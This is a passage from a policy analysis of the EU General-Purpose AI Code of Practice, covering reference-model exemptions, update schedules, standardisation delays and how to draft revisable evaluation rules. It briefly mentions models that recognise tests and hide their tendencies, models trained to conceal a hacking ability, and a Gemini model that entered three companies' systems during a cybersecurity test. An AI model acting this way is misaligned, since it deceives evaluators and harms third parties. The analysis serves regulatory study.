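The comparison depends on the quality of the light benchmarks, though. If both models score 98 per cent, the test can't show which is more dangerous. The company initially chooses the benchmarks, but they have to be at least state-of-the-art, so the AI Office could object to a saturated one. Benchmarks of ability also reveal little about a model's tendencies. The third condition covers only differences in tendencies that the company knows about, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, which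 would conceal its tendencies.

### Whether comparisons can form a chain

A company that compares model B with reference A might later want to compare model C with B, which the chapter doesn't expressly forbid. The chapter allows "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model could score two points more than the last, the fifth successor of a model that scored 60 could score 70. Each increase might look harmless, but comparing the last model directly with the first could show a real increase in risk.

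The wording of the appendix counts against such a chain. A model released after July 2025 can be a reference only if the company has completed the full risk assessment for it. If a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the model that relied on it. This implies that a model assessed under the exemptions has not had the full assessment, so it cannot be a reference.

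A company could reply that B did complete the process as it applied to B, because Appendix 3 makes an exception for similarly safe models. That reading is possible but weaker, because it makes the phrase about exempted parts hard to explain and because, under the preamble, the chapter should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The AI Office could settle this with one sentence of guidance.

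Without a chain, the company can still compare each new model directly with A, because a reference does not expire with age. It can also replace A with a more capable reference, but each new reference must first go through the full assessment, with outside evaluators.

### When a reference loses its status

A reference model stops qualifying if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An incident like this could provide such grounds if that model were a reference for cyber attacks or loss of control. Better elicitation could also disqualify an old reference model by showing that it can do more than anyone had realised.

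If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference for the later model or apply the whole code to it, including any parts of the assessment it had skipped. The later model could stay on the market in the meantime without outside evaluation.

The six months apply only to replacing the comparison or completing the skipped work, and the company may have to act on other duties sooner. If the incident also undermines its case that the later model is safe, the company must update the Model Report within a reasonable time. If the risk is no longer acceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

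But the company is usually the first to judge whether a reference has lost its status, and deciding that it has could lead to several months of extra testing for the company. American nuclear regulators had a clearer trigger for ending their exemption for a faulty formula, which was a drop of 50°F in the calculated temperature. AI evaluators have no comparable unit of danger, so "reasonable grounds" may be the best wording available. The pre-2025 route is still the clause most likely to outlast its usefulness, because it has a fixed entry date but no exit date.

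### Too prescriptive or too vague

During the drafting, technology companies complained that the code was too prescriptive. They feared it would turn general duties into detailed instructions and go beyond what the AI Act required. When Meta refused to sign the final text, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the Act.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped key performance indicators, measurable targets for checking whether a company has kept a commitment, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The draft also stated that readers should not expect such indicators in the final version. Dropping the indicators reduced the risk of lock-in, because a target based on the benchmarks of early 2025 would probably be useless by now, but it also left the AI Office with fewer common measures for comparing companies.

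Critics on the other side object that companies now set their own test. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she writes that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

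This understates what signatories have to disclose. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk, describe their tests to the AI Office and keep records of their key decisions. But the public may see only a summary with sensitive parts removed, and justifications written in each company's own terms are hard to compare. A November 2026 open letter, which Uuk summarises, raises the related problem that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Those who signed the letter want the EU to be able to check these declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results.

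GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that companies' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because they use different methods, baselines and report formats. Most evaluations have also focused on standard public versions of a model. They have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users a version that may carry different risks.

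GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Some of the nine would need new guidance or a revised code. Of these two, the standard format is easier to defend against the objection that it is too prescriptive. Two companies could run different uplift studies but both report how many people took part, what help the comparison group had and how much better the group using the model did. The AI Office could then compare the results, and either company could still change its test.

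The security appendix handles the same tension differently. It is much more prescriptive and lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption with at least 256-bit security. But each measure has a stated objective, and a company may substitute a different measure that achieves it. This gives an inexperienced company a clear default without binding an expert one to it. The approach suits security better than evaluation, because experts agree more about how to protect a file than about how to test whether a model is dangerous.

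The two objections partly concern different clauses, but they also reflect a trade-off. Vague evaluation clauses are unlikely to hold companies to an obsolete test, though they may let a company keep using one. More detailed clauses would help the AI Office object to such a test, but the Office would then have to keep the details up to date.

### The schedule for updating the code

The chairs wanted the Commission to publish an update procedure alongside the code. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies could plan for changes. The reviews would involve independent experts and affected parties but could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process. The chairs also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases",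 and continuing guidance from the AI Office as the technology changed.

The Commission addressed part of this in its opinion of 1 August 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office is expected to monitor how the code works and coordinate updates at least every two years. New technology, emerging risks or enforcement experience could prompt changes. Between updates, the Commission can issue guidance, which would be the quickest way to respond to an urgent threat. The Commission accepted the lack of performance indicators because it found the reporting commitments adequate for now.

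This goes further than the AI Act, since Article 56(8) sets no timetable. But a Commission opinion is not legally binding, and the code stays in force if the AI Office misses the date. The first update is due by 1 August 2027, counting from the opinion. If it takes as long as the original drafting, work would need to begin around the start of November 2026. The lighter process the chairs had in mind could start later.

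The Commission does not seem to have opened a review of the code by early December 2026. In September its page on the code still had the July 2025 text, with no sign of a revision. The AI Office has instead developed the code through workshops, a taskforce of signatories and published interpretations, such as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for one measure.

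Guidance can clarify what counts as state-of-the-art testing or whether comparisons may form a chain. It can't easily add a fifth specified risk or close the route for models released before July 2025, because those changes would contradict the text. A two-year update cycle is probably fast enough for such clauses, but it would be too slow for a named test, which might stop being useful six months after the update.

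## How the first years of compliance shape the later standard

The text of the EU code can stay the same for years while companies and the AI Office work out what it means in practice. Whoever writes the formal standard for general-purpose models will probably start from the tests, report formats and evaluators in use by then. The longer the standard takes, the more of this practice will already be established.

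### The wait for a standard

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission had chosen to test the code before starting work on standards for these models. This delay might leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Bertuzzi added that new technology and changes to the legal framework could make the standards less relevant by then.

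A year later, little has happened to contradict this. The European Commission had still not requested such standards in October 2026, and according to its *General FAQ*, the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal to replace the EU's general law on standards. If legislators adopt it, the first standard for frontier models may go through a different procedure from today's.

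One good reason to wait is that a standard written now would give a presumption of conformity to tests that may stay useful for only six months to a little over two years. But waiting also keeps the stopgap in use for longer. The duties began in August 2025, so by the start of 2030 they will have applied for 53 months, long enough for between two and nine successive tests of a model's abilities to stop being useful. If companies replace each test when that happens, the people drafting the standard will have plenty of experience to draw on, but if companies keep the first one, the standard may copy a test that stopped working years earlier.

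### How long the high-risk standards took

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first to appear, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about 41 months after the request. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several others.

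If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took equally long, it would cite the first one around June 2030. If it waited for the first update of the EU code, due by August 2027, the date would move to about January 2031. MLex's forecast of 2030 or later therefore looks realistic, even slightly optimistic.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to a complex task, limited resources, a very large and diverse committee that had to reach consensus, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover. A committee might work faster the second time, but most of these causes would apply again. Frontier evaluation also has less settled material to start from than quality management did. Even there, the Commission found that the existing international standard's goals and definitions did not match the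 AI Act, and asked for a new one.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups could still comment, and each draft would still go to a public enquiry open to national standards bodies and other interested parties. But if the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a final vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

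A standard can therefore come into use with faults that its drafters already know about. Suppose a national body points out during the enquiry that a draft accuracy test misses rare but serious errors. If the draft passes anyway and the Commission cites it, companies that use the test get the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaces it. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not reflect the law. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and promised to start preparing the next version immediately after publication, but they would be tempted to use the measure again if a frontier standard were late.

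Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and who could take part. But CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, had contributed to the first standard from the beginning.

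Outsiders have trouble following these disputes. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that it could not make the committee's minutes public because of data protection and copyright. In November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The minutes would matter to anyone trying to prove lock-in, because they could show who proposed a test, who objected and why the committee kept it.

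### Where details settle without a change to the code

Meanwhile the AI Office, companies and outside researchers are filling in the code's general clauses. Most of what they produce has no legal force.

| Where the detail comes from | What it specifies | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office's first information requests | What companies should be able to document | Companies must not give misleading answers |
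| Signatory taskforce | When a company may point to a rival's unsafe model | Nobody |
| Workshop report on external evaluators | How to score their qualifications and independence | Nobody |
| Report on Commitment 8 | A checklist for dividing up responsibility for risk | Nobody |
| Planned workshop on embedded evaluations | Nothing yet; it asks about access and publication | Nobody |
| METR's template framework | Sample risk tiers and safeguards | Nobody, unless a company adopts it |
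| Companies' published accounts | How a company believes it complies | Nobody directly |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets binding rules for its proceedings, but neither these rules nor the fines specify which test a company should run.

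The expectations behind the requests may have more influence on testing. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. This goes a little further than the Act, which requires companies that haven't signed to show adequate means of complying with the Act itself. If Mätzler is right, even Meta, which hasn't signed, has a reason to organise its evidence under the code's headings. The headings would then be harder to change, because companies that never accepted the code would also have built their records around them.

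The signatory taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026. Such a clause in a company's safety framework lets the company release a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without some limit, one reckless release could lower the standard for everyone. The discussion is not binding, but a company that routinely relied on such a clause could no longer claim to have misunderstood the Office's position.

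Nineteen organisations took part in the Office's July workshop on external evaluators. The European Commission had selected participants for their experience evaluating these models and their thinking on AI governance. The Office proposed to score evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal is not final, but a developer would be unwise to choose an evaluator that would score badly.

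A scoring system is useful because evaluators can easily claim to be independent, and their claims are hard to compare. It also lets established evaluators help decide what counts as good experience. A strict score could rule out so many applicants that a company can more easily use the code's exemption for a failed search for an evaluator.

Measure 8.1, part of the code's Commitment 8, requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. A European Commission report published in October 2026 interprets the measure, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a detailed checklist. The checklist consists of recommendations, but many compliance officers will follow it because that is easier than defending another arrangement. This seems fairly harmless,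 because a sensible division of responsibility, unlike a benchmark, does not go out of date when a new model appears.

The January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations could have a larger effect on testing. The European Commission asks what access embedded evaluators should have to a company's training data, internal usage logs and unreleased models. It also asks when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. These questions are open, but the invitation cites proposals from GovAI, the AI Evaluator Forum and the safety laboratory Apollo Research as examples, and participants will probably start from those.

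A workshop cannot amend the code, but Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. If the AI Office later concluded that embedded evaluation had become the state of the art for some risk, it could argue that the code already required signatories to use it. The clause should work this way when the new method is better, but the specialists' advice could also become outdated.

### A template from 2025

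METR's template framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), shows how quickly such advice can age. The code lets companies choose their own risk tiers, and the template offers some to copy. Its cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. One of its tiers for loss of control begins when a model can complete machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, with the same reliability, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed. For biological and chemical weapons, the template uses the benchmark performance of three models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, as a rough marker.

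Less than a year later, METR found agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. Software projects differ from hacking challenges, but a company that copied the eight-hour tiers in 2025 has probably had to add higher ones to comply with the code.

METR did not present these numbers as a standard. It noted that the code does not prescribe them and that the safeguards listed for a tier might be insufficient. Anyone can edit the template, so outdated numbers are not locked in. They would become a problem if several companies copied them, the AI Office accepted the result, and a later standard treated eight hours as established practice.

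Companies' own accounts of how they comply can spread in a similar way. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety and security work matched the code. Other companies don't have to follow such an account, but if the AI Office doesn't object to it, they have an example of what the office seems willing to accept.

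Companies had influenced the code even before it was finished. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the safety and security chapter with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. Where a clause matches existing practice, companies can comply cheaply and quickly, but a later standard based on compliance with the code could then partly consist of methods that companies chose before there was any law.

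### When a company's own documents define the rule

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) argues that companies are already writing the missing standards. A law sets a general requirement, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leaves the details to a standard. When the standard is late, a company still has to decide what meets the requirement, and it records its decision. If the company's system causes harm, a court or regulator has little else to judge the system against, so the company's record tends to become the "operational meaning of the regulation".

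The article traces the problem to engineers and lawyers, who rarely share a vocabulary. Engineers think about how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what rights people have. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight. It does not specify what a company should do if people can't effectively oversee the most accurate system, so the company makes that choice itself.

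Just Security supports the argument with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced an early correction. The case is good evidence that missing standards can let harm build up, but weaker evidence that an organisation's own documents come to define the law, because the scandal discredited the agency's approach and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

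The article also concedes that a court or regulator may reject what companies write. Its argument is a prediction about how the first cases will go, and there have been none yet for frontier models. It deals mainly with high-risk systems and hiring tools, for which companies have had less guidance than the EU code gives developers of frontier models.

It does propose a useful check, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a company against anything other than the company's own choices. Parts of the EU code pass. The elicitation clause, for example, lets the AI Office compare a company's testing effort with what real misusers do. The clause on risk tiers does worse, because the company defines both the tiers and the cut-offs. Just Security's prediction is therefore most likely to come true for that clause, and METR's template makes it easier for several companies to settle on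 the same tiers and cut-offs.

### Pressure from outside the companies

Companies do not seem to decide alone what the rules mean, because the AI Office has also asked about matters beyond their own documents. In November 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

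Events and outside research prompt these questions. A company that followed its framework perfectly could still have to explain why the framework missed an attack on a third party. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. All of these can provide evidence that a company would not have volunteered.

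But the answers still come from the companies, and so far the Commission has only asked questions. The open letter to the European Council, summarised by Uuk, urges EU leaders to back the Commission's information requests with full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. How the Commission handles the answers will test Just Security's argument. If it finds that a company's evaluation could not have detected the behaviour behind an incident and makes the company replace it, the company's documents will not have settled the matter. If it accepts a description of improved internal procedures without checking the tests, the argument will look stronger.

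### How similar the rules are elsewhere

California's safety rules for frontier models resemble the EU code in general structure. The table compares the code with the duties SB 53 places on large developers.

| Feature | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required; the AI Office receives it | Required; the company publishes it |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
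| Risk thresholds | Tiers based on capability for four named risks | The company describes the thresholds it uses |
| Loss of control, cyber attacks and weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Large-scale manipulation | Covered | Not named as a catastrophic risk |
| External evaluation | Required, with exemptions | The company describes how it uses outsiders |
| Compulsory benchmark or pass mark | None | None |

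The two texts probably resemble each other largely because leading developers had published voluntary safety frameworks before either text existed. They differ mainly in who sees the framework and whether external testing is compulsory. Neither law requires companies to use a particular test, so the similarity has not yet locked in a single evaluation method on both sides of the Atlantic.

SB 53 could still lead to the use of European evaluation methods in California. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A test that became normal under the EU code could therefore appear in a developer's Californian framework without the state legislature deciding to adopt it. European standards bodies could then cite the test's wide use when writing their own standards.

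Government testing institutes are also agreeing on methods. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) lists ten members of their international network, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. According to UK AISI, the network's guidance for outside evaluators covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities and keep results comparable. UK AISI also summarizes separate advice on reporting, under which evaluators should describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. This guidance is not law. Most of it concerns how to run and report a test well, so it should go out of date more slowly than an agreed list of tests would.

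### What a common test saves and what it costs to change

Shared evaluation rules have advantages. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and Christoph warns that without a common reporting structure a company could have to prepare separate packages for five jurisdictions. If a European report stated which version of a model the evaluators tested, what access they had and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, a regulator in Tokyo could decide whether to rely on it. This would help smaller countries most, because they can't afford to test every model themselves.

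A test shared by several regulators takes longer to replace. Suppose five regulators have agreed to require the same test and can replace it only when all five approve. Each year, every regulator that has not yet approved the replacement has an even chance of doing so. One regulator acting alone would take two years on average, while all five would take almost four, well beyond the useful life of most tests of a model's abilities.

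Real regulators influence each other's decisions. If the EU moved first, others might follow quickly, shortening the delay. They might also wait for each other, as the railway companies did with track gauges, which would lengthen it. A single test has another weakness. Developers everywhere would have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and any danger it missed would go unnoticed in all five places.

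Christoph suggests agreeing on how to report results while leaving the methods open, since different methods can reveal different risks. This keeps most of the savings from shared paperwork and lets one regulator try a better test without asking the rest. It saves less on testing, because a regulator that distrusts a method will still want another study. For frontier models, the extra testing seems worthwhile because nobody knows yet which tests are best, and an extra study is a small burden compared with the harm that could follow if every country missed the same danger.

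### Whether any practice is locked in yet

None of this evidence meets all three conditions for lock-in. The slow work on standards shows that procedure can delay a change, but no better standard for frontier models is waiting for approval. The eight-hour tiers in METR's template are probably out of date and anyone could write higher ones, but nothing prevents a company from doing so. The AI Office's interpretations are only months old, and nobody has shown that they have failed.

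Several things could make later changes harder, though. Companies are building records around the code's three chapters, a small group of evaluators is helping to define good evaluation, and the standards bodies have shown that under pressure they will publish a standard before dealing with comments on it. This faster procedure comes closest to meeting all the conditions for lock-in. If an enquiry identified a faulty test and a workable replacement, and the Commission cited the standard anyway, the first two conditions would be met on the day of publication. A long delay before the corrected version would meet the third. For now, this could happen only with the high-risk standards.

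A practice could also lock in under the code itself, and outsiders might not see it. To detect this, someone would have to compare the tests companies report over several years with those the best evaluators were using at the time. Only the AI Office receives all those reports, so it could notice early if most developers were still submitting results from the same test two years later.

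## How to write an evaluation requirement that can be revised

How hard it is for a regulator to replace an outdated test depends partly on how the drafter worded the requirement. Suppose an office is writing a rule that requires testing whether AI models can break into company networks. It has a test that works today but will probably stop working within a year or two. The drafter has to decide which parts of the rule stay fixed, how the rest can change and who will make the changes.

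### State what the test has to show

The drafter should describe the danger before naming any test. A rule on network attacks, for example, might require an evaluation to show whether a model, with the tools and money available to a criminal gang, could take control of a typical medium-sized company's network. It could also require that the result differ between a model that can do this and one that can't, and that another qualified team be able to reproduce the result.

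This makes the first condition for lock-in much easier to check. If strong and weak models start getting the same result, the test no longer meets the rule's terms, and nobody has to guess what the drafters wanted. A developer can comply with a rule that only names a test by running that test, whatever it measures.

A requirement that states a purpose is vaguer than one that names a test. Two honest evaluators could disagree about how well a typical company defends its network, and a developer may choose the interpretation that suits it. Companies also want to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator, so most rules will still need to name some methods.

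### Put named methods in an annex

The main text can hold the requirements that should last, such as validity, reproducibility, independence and access. Named tests, score cut-offs, numbers of attempts and time limits can go in an annex with a quicker amendment procedure, such as a published proposal and 30 days of comments. The quicker procedure is essential because an annex can otherwise be as hard to amend as the main text, as Appendix K of the American reactor rule was because it was part of the regulation.

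The European Commission says it will invite signatories of the EU code to sign any updated text, and that they can withdraw at any time. A new test would apply only to companies that accepted the new version, and each update would give a reluctant company an occasion to leave. A future version could ask signatories to agree in advance to changes to the annex, with a right to object publicly within 60 days.

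The argument against an annex is that technical details can determine who has obligations. Raising a cut-off from 20 to 60 per cent might exempt every model on the market from extra safeguards, and few outsiders read annexes. Any change that would exempt models from a requirement that already applies to them should go through the slower procedure.

### Allow other methods that meet a burden of proof

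A rule can let a developer use a different test if the developer shows that it detects the danger at least as well as the required one. Developers can then adopt better methods before the regulator revises the rule, but the drafter has to decide how much proof to require.

In a hypothetical trial, evaluators train 20 models to hide a hacking ability. The approved test catches 12 of them and a proposed test catches 15. With so few models, the new test could have caught more by chance even if it is slightly worse. If the rule required near certainty that the new test is no worse, an applicant might have to train more than a hundred models, and few would try. A reasonable compromise is to accept the new test for a year based on the trial's results and require more evidence for renewal. The trial should also include models without the ability, because a test that flags every model would catch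 all 20.

Developers have a reason to propose tests that make their models look safe, so an independent body should choose the trial models and keep them secret. The regulator also needs staff to judge applications and a deadline for answering them. Even then, as with the reactor rule, this option can't replace regular revision.

### Choose a review clause, a sunset clause or both

If nobody acts, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while one with a sunset clause expires. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) points out that this default is the only formal difference between permanent and temporary laws, but that it matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. A test's supporters have to argue for keeping it under a sunset clause, whereas a review clause usually leaves its critics to argue for change, as happened in the reviews of the Data Encryption Standard.

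Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where the first judgement is likely to be wrong and better information is expected. A permanent law is better when the first judgement is probably right. The first tests of frontier models are likely to need correcting as better information arrives, so a temporary law suits them.

One of his examples is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, in which Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. By the time the Act passed, the market had already recovered significantly from the September 2001 attacks. The time limit gave Congress a chance to correct a hasty decision, but Congress has since renewed the programme several times.

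Broad sunset laws, which end agencies and their rules unless a review justifies them, have a disappointing record. The first American state passed one in 1976, and half the states eventually had some version. Interest soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and their benefits were uncertain. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the laws had abolished only trivial regulations.

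Kysar (2011) disputes Gersen's main argument and finds that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This is a fair objection to a rule that only has an expiry date, since the date alone produces no evidence. The objection is weaker if the rule also requires someone to collect the evidence before that date.

A drafter also shouldn't count on a sunset clause to win over opponents. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, asked 1,639 American adults to judge proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance. Some versions had no sunset clause, some had a fixed one, and some had one that depended on an evaluation. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants weren't legislators and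 AI wasn't among the topics, so this is only indirect evidence about a safety code.

Gersen's analysis also suggests that people who dislike a rule have little reason to try to change it early if it will soon expire. A test adopted for three years that proves inadequate in the first might therefore stay in use for the other two because its critics are waiting for it to expire.

The best arrangement is probably to put a review clause in the main text and a sunset clause on each method named in the annex. The duty to evaluate models would then never lapse by accident, and the regulator would have to give reasons for keeping a method.

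### What compulsory reviews have achieved

A promise to review a rule may not lead to a review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had both committed to re-examining a rule and gathered new evidence for the purpose. Of the 32 candidates they found, five qualified. Six of the rejected candidates were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Their search was informal, so five in 32 is not a reliable success rate, but the result gives drafters reason to be wary of a review clause when nothing ensures that the review will happen.

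The air quality programme was the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the new research, an outside committee checks the summary, and then officials consider whether to change the limit.

These reviews changed what the rules covered. The limit on airborne particles first applied to all sizes. After studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA changed the limit to cover only those under 10 micrometres, and later added a separate limit for those under 2.5. The workplace exposure limits, which had no such review cycle, mostly stayed as they were in 1971. The comparison is imperfect because Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on particles, and OSHA had to meet different legal tests.

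But the EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. The table takes the position as of April 2026 from *NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, and adds five years to each date.

| Pollutant | Last completed review | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 2024 | Limit on fine particles lowered | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2020 | Kept | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | Kept | 2024 |
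| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | Kept | 2023 |
| Lead | 2016 | Kept | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | Kept | 2016 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue, one by about ten years. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of the agency, found that the EPA had also missed 84 per cent of more than 1,000 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, by an average of 4.3 years. Most of those deadlines had nothing to do with reviewing the limits.

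An expiry date for named tests takes effect even when nobody sues, whereas a review deadline that depends on lawsuits works only while somebody wants the review to happen. Citizens can sue the EPA over a late review, and this has worked before. Esworthy (2015), in *Air Quality*, notes that the particle limits of January 2013, which followed a review in 2006, partly resulted from a court order and a consent agreement. But as of April 2026 nobody was suing over the EPA's late reviews. According to Jenner & Block, environmental groups were holding back because they expected the current administration to reach a decision they would dislike.

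### How long a named method should stay in force

A simple formula helps to set the expiry date. Suppose the regulator chooses a method D months before it takes effect and keeps it in force for T months. The method is useful for L months, counted from the day of the choice. It is already D months old when it takes effect and D + T months old when it expires, so it is outdated for the last D + T − L months. As a share of its time in force, that is:

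(D + T − L) / T

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

Suppose an evaluation method stays current for 12 months after it is chosen (L), takes effect 9 months after it is chosen (D), and stays in force for 24 months before it is revised (T). It is then outdated for 21 of its 24 months in force, or 87.5 per cent of the time. If D is 3 months and T is 12, it is outdated for 3 months of 12, or 25 per cent.

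The nine-month value for D roughly matches the time it took to draft the EU code. Drafting began in September 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, and ended in July 2025. Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025) puts the process at eleven months, which would raise the first result to about 96 per cent. The EU code names no compulsory test, so these figures describe what would have happened if it had named one.

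The value of L is an assumption. The evidence on frontier tests suggested anything from six months to a little over two years, so a drafter should try several values.

| Useful life (L) | D = 9, T = 24 | D = 3, T = 24 | D = 9, T = 12 | D = 3, T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| 12 months | 87.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 18 months | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 24 months | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

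If an evaluation method has a useful life of 12 months, faster drafting alone or a shorter term alone still leaves it outdated most of the time, so the regulator needs both. With nine months between choosing a method and its taking effect (D = 9), keeping the outdated share at 25 per cent or less would mean replacing the method every four months, which is hardly practical. Cutting that delay to three months allows a term of a full year within the same limit.

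The formula assumes that a test suddenly stops being useful, whereas most tests weaken gradually. It also leaves out the cost of switching. In the earlier example of ten developers, a new test took about 22 months to recover its cost, so replacing it every year would lose money. Short terms make sense mainly when updates are cheap, for instance when the regulator adds harder tasks but keeps the same software and report format.

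### Add triggers for an early review

A test can fail well before its expiry date, so the rule should list events that force an earlier decision. For the network test, these might be:

- the best models from three developers all score above 90 per cent;
- a model causes a serious incident that the test should have predicted;
- two independent teams show that another test finds dangers this one misses;
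- most models show signs of recognising the test.

Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes that the EU code already requires each company to review its own safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if certain events trigger a review. The regulator could commit to reviewing the code's own clauses on the same terms.

A trigger has to lead to a decision. McCray and colleagues rejected several programmes that studied the effects of old rules without changing them. The US highway safety agency, for example, had published a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule. The drafter could therefore require the regulator to publish, within 60 days of a trigger, its decision to keep, change or suspend the test and the reasons for it.

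Aviation shows that triggers can work when investigators are ready in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every American civil aviation accident and recommends changes, but other bodies decide whether to make them. The Board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and McCray and colleagues report that the responsible authorities carried out over 80 per cent of them.

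The main objection is that developers can manipulate a numerical trigger for revision. A company that wants to keep a familiar test could report a score just below the threshold. Using results from several developers makes this harder, as does letting outside evaluators report that a trigger has been met. Too many triggers would also keep the regulator busy with false alarms, so a short list is better, even if it leaves some out.

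### Name and fund whoever must propose the replacement

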